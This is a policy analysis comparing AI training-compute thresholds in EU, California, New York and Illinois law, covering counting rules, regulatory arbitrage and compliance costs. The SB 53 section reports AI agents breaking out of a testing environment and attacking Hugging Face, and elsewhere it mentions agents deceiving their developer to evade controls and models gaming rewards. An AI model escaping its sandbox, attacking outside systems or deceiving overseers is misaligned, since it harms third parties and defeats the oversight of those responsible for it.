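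Regulators would also have to agree on how to convert chips to operations. If one assumed 40% utilisation and another the full 16-bit peak, customers would reach the same 10^25 threshold at 3,250 chips in one country and 1,300 in the other. Regulators would need to settle who receives the report, too. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. Without such an arrangement, two governments with identical thresholds could each demand a report on the same customer, and the provider might break one country's privacy law by complying with the other's demand.

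## Choosing the number: what 10^25 catches and 10^26 misses

Regulators who agree on how to count training compute still have to choose a number. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered most of the leading models, and one of 10^26 almost none of them. Much less information is available for 2026. Anthropic, which wants the lower threshold, has said a little about its own models, and the investor David Sacks, who opposes it, has given a rough figure for the industry's leading models.

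### The models above each threshold

Epoch AI compiled its list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP from recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total is almost certainly higher now. Epoch's researchers gave a training-compute figure for 25 of the models, which is enough to see which ones a threshold between the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26 would have covered.

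| Threshold | Models at or above it, out of 25 | Examples that drop out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | 2 | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 |

The two models still above the threshold at 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Some of the eight models without a figure, which include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also be above 10^26.

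Doubling the EU threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have removed nine of the 25 models. Epoch roughly estimated Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each, based on benchmark scores, so the true figure for either model could be below 10^25 or above 2 × 10^25.

Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate would give about 45 at the start of 2028, though that is simple interpolation and not Epoch's forecast. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

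### How much compute the models of 2026 took

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. According to IT之家, he thinks outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, and that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms. He acknowledged that publishing such numbers has a competitive downside.

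He gave no total for any model and no counting method, so the statement is hard to use. A model that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP under the EU's counting rule could fall below 10^26 if Anthropic left out the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it has proposed a 10^25 threshold since June 2026 and the statement supports that proposal. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26.

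Epoch's older estimates, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 between 3.4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fit his account reasonably well. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the March 2026 rental price and 25% utilisation, that would pay for about 38 runs of 10^26 FLOP. But it doesn't show that Anthropic has done one, because a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and may never do a run that large.

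Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article gives no source or counting method for his figure. The figure is plausible for the largest runs, since Grok-3 had used nearly half that much by early 2025.

Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. McCandlish referred only to "most" Claude models, so another could be larger, and other companies may train less efficiently. But Sacks used the hundredfold gap between 10^25 and 10^27 to argue that the lower threshold would include developers of less capable systems. If McCandlish is right, some models in that gap are among the best available, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to what they can do.

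Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would therefore need no transparency report under California's SB 53. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could publish nothing.

### The Hugging Face attack and SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish used the case to argue against the 10^26 compute threshold, saying that reliance on it had kept the incident outside the law.

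That explanation is doubtful, because SB 53 also has a threshold for harm, and a break-in that injures nobody doesn't meet it, however much compute was used to train the model. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a high bar for reportable incidents, based on consequences such as deaths. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists loss of control only where it results in death or bodily injury.

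OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if its agents had deceived the company itself to get around its controls, unless the exception for tests designed to provoke deception applied. The incident could also have been excluded if the models' training compute was below 10^26.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore probably not have made the attack reportable. Anthropic's own federal proposal has the same weakness, because it also makes loss of control reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The case is good evidence that SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to set the compute threshold.

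Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier and broader SB 1047. The attack may also have legal consequences even without a report. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

Newsom responded to the attacks in September by ordering state agencies to recommend changes to the law. In response, the state's Government Operations Agency produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that drew on four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the report on 18 November. The recommendations would change what AI companies have to do much more than which models the law covers. The governor's summary does not propose replacing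 10^26 with another figure.

The recommendations address the problem in the Hugging Face case. Companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. CalMatters adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would also set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.

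Accounts differ on who would have to meet these standards. The governor's summary refers to "all AI companies", while Wiblin says they would apply to every large frontier company. If legislators keep SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, a company whose models were all trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations would be exempt from the new duties, however capable those models were.

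A quarterly report would also show how each company divides its computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, which the state could cap. If a company's AI ran a hundred experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, every model would stay below the EU and Californian thresholds, but the report would show the total of 10^26 FLOP.

Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work unless the law defines AI research carefully. None of this is law yet. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has endorsed the standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap.

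### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal and the cost to smaller developers

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would publish safety frameworks and six-monthly risk reports, and engage an independent evaluator. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

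The second condition makes this very different from the EU's 10^25. The table applies three sets of rules to hypothetical companies with no other large models.

| Developer and its model | EU, if it sells there | California | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $80 million in revenue and $200 million in AI research spending; 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
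| Research company with no revenue and $2 billion in AI research spending; 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Covered |
| AI company with $5 billion in AI revenue; 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Covered |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue, little of it from AI, and $800 million in AI research spending; 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with the heavier duties | Not covered |

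Sacks's objection is mostly about cost. Safety testing and paperwork have fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb more easily than a start-up, so a rule that applies to both may help the larger company compete. This is a real concern about a 10^25 threshold on its own. Renting chips for a run that size costs about $26 million at 25% utilisation. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more chip performance each year, the same run will cost about $8 million in three years, and more small companies will be able to reach the threshold.

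But this objection has little force against Anthropic's proposal, which would exempt the start-up in the table. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

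Exempting small firms would not fully satisfy Sacks. In a September 2026 post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if their models worried them. He objected to evaluators with ties to Anthropic policing competitors that are not at the frontier. A revenue test would still cover a rival with $600 million in AI revenue, even if its models were two years behind.

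Anthropic has since turned its ideas into a draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, criticised the draft for overriding state law without a strong enough federal standard in return. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise that part. Under the published framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes.

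### Why a fixed number becomes less accurate

If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years. McCandlish thinks this progress could speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

Regulators have reasons to revise the number in both directions. More efficient training makes models below a fixed threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But models just above the threshold also fall further behind the frontier as the largest runs grow, which is a reason to raise it. A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen, should give more weight to the first reason, while one that wants to watch only the most advanced developers should give more to the second. Anthropic's framework notes that the compute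 needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

Distillation can make the drop much faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *What I learned this week*, supposes that a trillion tokens of output might capture most of what a frontier model can do, though he says he has no idea whether that is the right number. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25 million. Training a student model with 100 billion active parameters on them takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The student would also need earlier training on ordinary text, but ten trillion tokens of that would bring the total to only 6.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to generate the teacher's output, which adds 2 × 10^23 if the teacher is the same size as the student.

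Frontier companies hide their models' intermediate reasoning to make distillation harder. Patel doubts this will work, partly because a customer can ask the model to write its reasoning somewhere else.

A developer can also leave training unchanged and use more compute when the model runs. Suppose a model finds a working solution to a problem in 10% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. With 100 billion active parameters and 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 22 take about 4.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which is negligible compared with the training run. Repeated attempts work best where success is easy to check, as it often is in hacking, where it is clear whether the program got in.

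Ansari suggests in *Beyond Training* that this kind of extra work could reduce the training compute needed for an ability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. These figures are illustrative, and the saving surely varies widely between tasks. He also lists three other ways to stay below a threshold, taken from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. The EU's counting rule covers much of this because it includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for training reused weights. No current threshold includes the compute used to answer users.

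Critics disagree about how much this matters. In Ansari's review, Hooker considers the relationship between compute and risk too unstable to use for regulation, while Pistillo and colleagues would keep compute thresholds but add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. The second position seems more reasonable for now, because each extra attempt costs money, which makes extra attempts a less convenient substitute for a better model when there are millions of users. A single attacker, however, may need to succeed only once.

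### Capability, relative and developer-based triggers

Jared Kaplan's capability scores allow a rough comparison between compute and capability triggers. The table sets those that IT之家 reports beside Epoch's compute estimates.

| Model | Training compute, Epoch's estimate | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 130 |
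| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 140 |
| o1 | No figure | 142.5 |
| o3 | No figure | 149 |

A compute threshold of 5 × 10^25 would include GPT-4.5 and exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a threshold of 140 on the capability index would do the opposite. Small differences are unreliable because the compute figures are uncertain and the index is one company's internal measure. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on roughly the same estimated compute, which suggests that compute alone doesn't identify the most capable models.

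Kaplan would combine benchmark scores with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Most of these measures, like the classified tests under order 14409, come too late to give a regulator notice before training starts, and someone has to keep them current.

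OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss as a shared measure. Its advantage is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss leaves out everything after pre-training and depends on the data and on how each company divides text into tokens. Kaplan's figures illustrate the first problem, since a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Zvi also worries that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways nobody intended.

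A relative threshold moves with the largest training runs. The number of models it selects doesn't necessarily grow every year, because it depends on how many developers keep up with the leader. But one unusually large run can change which other models it selects. Suppose the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. Before Grok-3, the largest on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped below it without becoming any less capable.

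The regulator would also have to know how large the biggest run was. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 is right, a one-tenth threshold would now be 10^26, but if Grok-3 were still the largest, the threshold would be less than half that. A developer planning a run can't work out its duties from a figure that its competitors keep secret, so the regulator would have to collect the compute totals and publish the threshold in advance.

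A developer-based trigger, such as a revenue test, is easy to check from accounts and can cover every model from a large AI company, including efficient ones and those it never releases. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines size criteria with a separate requirement based on the capabilities of the company's systems. The size criteria include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than 500 AI employees and training above 10^26 FLOP, a figure that a commission could adjust.

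A rule that covered every model from a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research would apply to Anthropic's models below 10^26, regardless of what the company's compute totals include. It would miss a small company that distilled one of those models for $25 million.

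## Regulatory arbitrage between different thresholds

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how to do something so that a lighter rule applies. A developer planning to train a model with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP has a motive for it, because the EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, while the US state laws would not apply. But training the model elsewhere, which is the simplest method, mostly doesn't work.

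### What connects a developer to each law

The AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). It therefore applies to a company that trains in Texas and sells in Paris, but generally not to one that trains in Frankfurt and sells only in the United States. The European Commission (2025) counts a model as placed on the market if the company offers it in the EU through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot, among other routes. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

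It is less clear what connection to California a developer must have for SB 53 to apply. The law's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cover any person who trains a frontier model and don't mention where the person, the chips or the customers are. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's law applies only if at least some development, deployment or operation takes place in the state.

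Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls them "materially identical". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before the governor signed it, has in-state wording like New York's only for the disclosure statement that large developers must file. The annual audit clause has no such wording, so on a literal reading a company that withdrew from Illinois would still need an audit.

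A court might well reject that reading. The Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine, bars US states from unduly burdening commerce beyond their borders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's in-state clause could help the law survive such a challenge. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. That is a sensible working assumption, though for California it rests on the law having no territorial limit.

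| Law | Connection to the developer | Effect of moving the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Places the model on the EU market | None |
| California SB 53 | No territorial test in the definitions | None under the text |
| New York RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | None if New York customers still use the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | In-state activity for the disclosure statement; no territorial test for the audit | None if Illinois customers still use the model |

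### A run of 5 × 10^25 sold in both markets

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans a language model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for customers in the United States and the EU. In the EU, it has to:

- notify the Commission, usually before training starts
- appoint a representative in the EU
- keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model
- adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data
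- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

California, New York and Illinois impose no frontier-model duties for this model because its training compute is below 10^26 operations. California encourages developers to report safety incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require it. The company would therefore avoid everything on the list by leaving the EU market.

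A developer that leaves the EU market to avoid its rules would have to clearly and unequivocally exclude use of its model there. Otherwise, if an American customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in Europe, the European Commission still treats the developer as the provider. With the exclusion, the customer becomes the provider and takes on systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't train and may know little about. A customer with European business would probably choose another model, so the developer could also lose sales in the United States by leaving the EU.

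Whether a company would gain financially by leaving the European market depends mostly on how much it earns there. Suppose a company has $400 million in annual European sales and keeps 30% as profit. Leaving would lose it $120 million a year, while a compliance team of 100 people at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, so it would make more by staying. A start-up with $2 million in European sales might reasonably leave, even if compliance cost it only $3 million. These hypothetical figures illustrate why the EU threshold is more likely to drive away small suppliers than large ones.

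### Withholding or delaying a release

Companies sometimes withhold AI products from the EU. In September 2026 Apple launched a new version of its Siri assistant in the UK but not in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple hasn't fully explained why. Ben Wood, an analyst ITPro interviewed, attributes the dispute over EU rules to closed parts of Apple's platform, such as its private cloud system, which he thinks don't comply.

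Apple's case is weak evidence about compute thresholds. Apple built the new features with Google, which has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so the 10^25 threshold is unlikely to be the obstacle. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to data protection rules as a cause of delays. Changing the threshold wouldn't alter those rules or settle Apple's dispute. No company appears to have publicly blamed the 10^25 presumption for a delayed release.

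Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. A developer unsure how the Commission will use these powers may prefer to launch elsewhere first. It is also unclear what providers must do before a model reaches the market. Orrick notes that the AI Office had promised to explain this, but that the final guidelines contain no significant explanation.

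A common threshold would remove one reason to delay a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but would change nothing for one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is already above every threshold. Clarifying what providers must do before release would help in both cases, as would a deadline for the Commission's decision when a provider contests the presumption.

### Stopping just below a threshold

The company in the example would have to cut its run by at least 80% to avoid the EU presumption, and would end up with a much weaker model. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid it by cutting about 10%. Staying under a threshold is therefore attractive mainly to developers who are close to it, and they would have this incentive even if every country used the same threshold.

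Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP and attributes the low totals to efficient training, so its statement doesn't show that it was avoiding California's law. Economists usually look for this kind of avoidance by checking whether an unusual number of cases fall just below a threshold. Outsiders can't do that reliably for training compute, because Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of that size would give an estimate of 4.3 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26, so developers could be clustering just below 10^26 without outsiders noticing.

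Two companies could also divide the training. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues training it with 2 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the result is arguably a frontier model of 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. New York and Illinois partly address this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. SB 53's definitions don't contain that phrase. In the EU, hiring a contractor for the last stage of training doesn't reduce the compute counted, because the Commission treats work done on the provider's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle.

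California could close most of this gap by copying the "acting in concert" wording. Regulators could also require confidential reports from anyone above, say, half the threshold, so they could check directly for clustering.

### Putting the model in a separate company

The revenue test in the three state laws gives developers a reason to move a model into a smaller company. The EU presumption has no revenue test, so the same move achieves little there. If a parent company has a subsidiary develop a model and then sells the model in the EU under the parent's own name, the parent is the provider.

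An ordinary subsidiary doesn't escape the state laws either. All three combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. If a company with $5 billion in revenue moves its AI laboratory into a wholly owned firm with $80 million in revenue, the laboratory is still a large frontier developer. If the parent keeps only 30% of the shares and no longer controls the laboratory, the parent's revenue doesn't count. The laboratory would then be an ordinary frontier developer and wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois, pay for an audit.

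Giving up control of a valuable laboratory is a large sacrifice to make to avoid those duties, and no company appears to have publicly done so for this reason. An independent laboratory that already has a rich minority investor is more likely to benefit. Privately held companies must name anyone who owns at least 5% in their New York disclosure statements, which would reveal such arrangements, but only large frontier developers have to file these statements.

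Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes an earlier version of New York's law that let regulators look behind a company structure set up in bad faith. The replacement text omits this clause. Restoring it would help against deliberate avoidance. Requiring every frontier developer to disclose its owners would also identify investors whose influence falls short of control. Anthropic's proposed spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory regardless of who owned it.

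### Using the model only internally

The EU's duties mostly depend on whether a model is placed on the market, while California's begin with training. A company could therefore train a large model, keep it for its own research and sell Europeans a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs.

For example, training the unreleased teacher might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the student 3 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the teacher's text. The EU count for the student leaves out the teacher's training, so the student is below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could argue that the teacher was essential for providing the student and was therefore on the market too. The company could answer that the teacher's role ended before the student went on sale.

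Developers keep models internal for many ordinary reasons, such as high running costs or unfinished safety tests, so an unreleased model is not in itself evidence of arbitrage. The EU could deal with this example through a narrow change to its counting rule, including the teacher model's training compute in the student's total when the same company trains both. The company knows that figure, so the usual practical objection to counting it doesn't apply.

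### What a common number would leave unchanged

Most of these incentives don't depend on the difference between 10^25 and 10^26. The table shows what would remain if the EU and the three states all adopted the same number.

| Source of the incentive | Example | Would a common number remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers | Keeping a 5 × 10^25 model out of the EU | Yes, to the extent that the number is the cause |
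| Different duties | Avoiding the EU's evaluation requirement for a 2 × 10^26 model | No |
| Different counting rules | Generating private synthetic data, which the EU counts and California doesn't mention | No |
| Different triggers | Keeping a model internal | No |
| Different revenue tests | Moving a laboratory out of its parent's control | No |
| Different enforcement | Giving priority to the law with the largest fines | No |

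California, New York and Illinois share a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but only Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028. A large developer above the threshold therefore still has a reason to prefer California's law to Illinois's, though it would be hard to avoid Illinois's law without abandoning customers there.

Enforcement differs even more between the EU and the states. For the San Francisco company, the maximum EU fine of about $60 million is 60 times California's maximum for one violation. New York's and Illinois's bills allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation. California's civil penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP therefore has duties in both California and the EU, but a much stronger financial reason to comply in the EU.

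In late August 2026 the Commission also sent companies requests for information about safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't imply that any company broke the law.

### Do strict thresholds drive development abroad?

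Critics often object that the EU threshold pushes AI development out of Europe. There is no complete public record of where large training runs take place, so the developers' home countries have to serve as a rough substitute. The companies that trained the largest models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are all American, which at first sight supports the objection.

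American companies were already ahead when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold does not explain their early lead. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December. Neither company has its headquarters in the UK or Japan, which have no statutory compute threshold, although Google's main AI laboratory grew out of a London start-up.

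A French company that moved its training to Texas would still have the same EU duties if it kept selling to French customers, so the objection that the threshold drives companies away rests on a mistake about the law. If it did, the clearest sign would be that companies had stopped supplying the EU, and the Commission's 30 or more replies suggest that many have not. The duties could still make it harder for a European start-up to raise money or win its first customers, and looking at where existing developers are based reveals little about start-ups that never got that far. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, which is too recent to judge their effect on where companies build their next data centres.

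## Deciding whether to share a threshold or keep national ones

A common number would remove only some of the incentives for regulatory arbitrage, so the case for one needs other support. Advocates also expect it to lower compliance costs, make reports comparable and provide a basis for later agreements. Bommasani and colleagues say harmonisation across jurisdictions is critical to reducing the burden on developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants to harmonise national rules so that an international agency can monitor them. A shared number might help with only one of these aims.

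### How much of the cost comes from the number

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) separates the cost of compliance by duty and by training compute. The group, which favours regulation, priced the strictest draft rules then under negotiation. Its assumptions give these costs per model:

| Cost per model | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €483,000 | €644,000 |
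| External evaluation | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 0.42% | 0.07% |

All of this cost comes from the duties. The table doesn't include the work of calculating training compute and comparing it with two thresholds, which a common threshold would simplify. A developer with a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to do the same evaluations whether or not the EU and California shared a threshold. A developer with a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would save money if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but only because the EU duties would no longer apply. The EU could make that change without an agreement with California.

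The estimates are rough and probably low. They assume that a company already tests its models for dangerous behaviour and needs five extra staff, for four months at 10^25 FLOP and just over five months at 10^26. The percentages also look small because the investment includes buying the chips, which brings it to €234 million at 10^25 FLOP. The same compliance work would be about 4% of the $26 million it would cost to rent chips for a run of that size. If compliance actually cost twenty times as much, it would be 8.4% of the investment at 10^25 and 1.4% at 10^26. The duties would still be the cause of that burden, which would be serious for a small company.

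A duty that only requires reporting costs much less. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that it would take each of 15 companies about 330 hours a year. That would cost about $33,000 at $100.61 an hour, a wage for lawyers that *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) takes from a Californian assessment. Rinehart reports that three industry groups thought the Department's estimate of the hours far too low, and that the head of a crypto-payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even $815,500 is only 0.3% of the rent for a 10^26 run. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, whose estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, but these deserve little weight. *Automated Compliance* (2026) argues that AI may make many compliance tasks cheap, which would weaken the cost argument further.

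Developers can already reuse much of their work across jurisdictions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework that addresses both California's law and the EU's code of practice, because the duties overlap even though the thresholds differ. A shared threshold would not help where the duties themselves differ, as they do for incident reporting. According to CSIS, the EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for several other harms. A company that also operates in California has to classify the same incident under a different set of categories. Shared incident categories would probably save it more work than a shared threshold of 10^25 or 10^26.

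### Comparable reports and fewer gaps

With a shared threshold, regulators would receive reports on the same models and could check them against each other. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission now has a compute estimate and California has no figure to compare it with. But California doesn't collect compute figures even for models above its 10^26 threshold, and regulators with different counting rules would still receive different totals for the same model.

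Whatever the threshold, governments would also depend on developers to say that the rule applies to them and to disclose all the relevant runs. Bommasani and colleagues warn about an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether they were in scope. It led to widespread "null compliance", in which a company publishes nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the rule. Ansari notes that governments also have no technical way to confirm that developers' disclosures are complete.

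How much a shared threshold would help close gaps in coverage depends on which number governments choose. If the EU and California both used 10^25, California's duties would apply to more models. If both used 10^26, the gap would close because the EU would stop covering some models it covers today. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 23 of the 25 models with a compute figure would have lost the EU presumption. Even with a shared number, coverage wouldn't match exactly. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that the EU's AI Office can exempt models above the threshold and include models below it.

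### A basis for later agreements

Belfield makes the most ambitious case for convergence. He starts with national rules that require developers to notify the government of large training runs. Governments would then add risk assessments before training, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check that each country's rules met a common standard. Countries that failed the check would lose access to advanced AI chips, which would give them a reason to take part.

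An agency like this would need a common definition of a frontier training run, or it could not tell whether a country was missing a run. Belfield's plan therefore supports a shared threshold for detection and notification, but it doesn't require every country to attach the same duties to that threshold. He wrote in September 2024, when the US order was still in force and he could describe 10^26 as an emerging standard. He acknowledged that his plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made large, concentrated runs less important.

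People who design treaties haven't agreed on a number either. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four specify one. Those four would ban training above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. A government that agreed to a reporting threshold of 10^26 would therefore still have to negotiate nearly all the terms of a ban if it later wanted one.

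### Reasons for keeping different numbers

Bommasani and colleagues favour harmonisation, but they also advise governments to choose thresholds that fit their regulatory aims. They agree with earlier researchers that a single threshold metric can't suit every purpose. Compliance costs support this advice. Almost any company that can pay for a 10^25 run can afford a $33,000 report, but a $50 million compliance programme would cost nearly twice as much as the chips. A government that wants such a programme should set a higher threshold, or exempt small companies in some other way.

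But this argument is hard to use in defence of the present arrangement, because the EU imposes heavier duties than California and has a lower threshold. A European official could reply that providers can contest the presumption, and that the EU is trying to prevent more kinds of harm. CSIS contrasts the American focus on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage with the EU's wider concerns, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A model too weak to help with a biological weapon may still be good enough to manipulate people, so a government worried about manipulation has a reason to look at smaller models.

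Governments also differ in what they stand to lose. California is home to many of the leading developers and would bear most of the economic loss if its rules held them back. A country that only imports models has less to lose from a low threshold, unless suppliers avoid its market because of the rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (August 2025), OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned Governor Newsom that inconsistent rules would help Chinese competitors and might leave California behind. His concern applies more to strict duties than to differences in thresholds.

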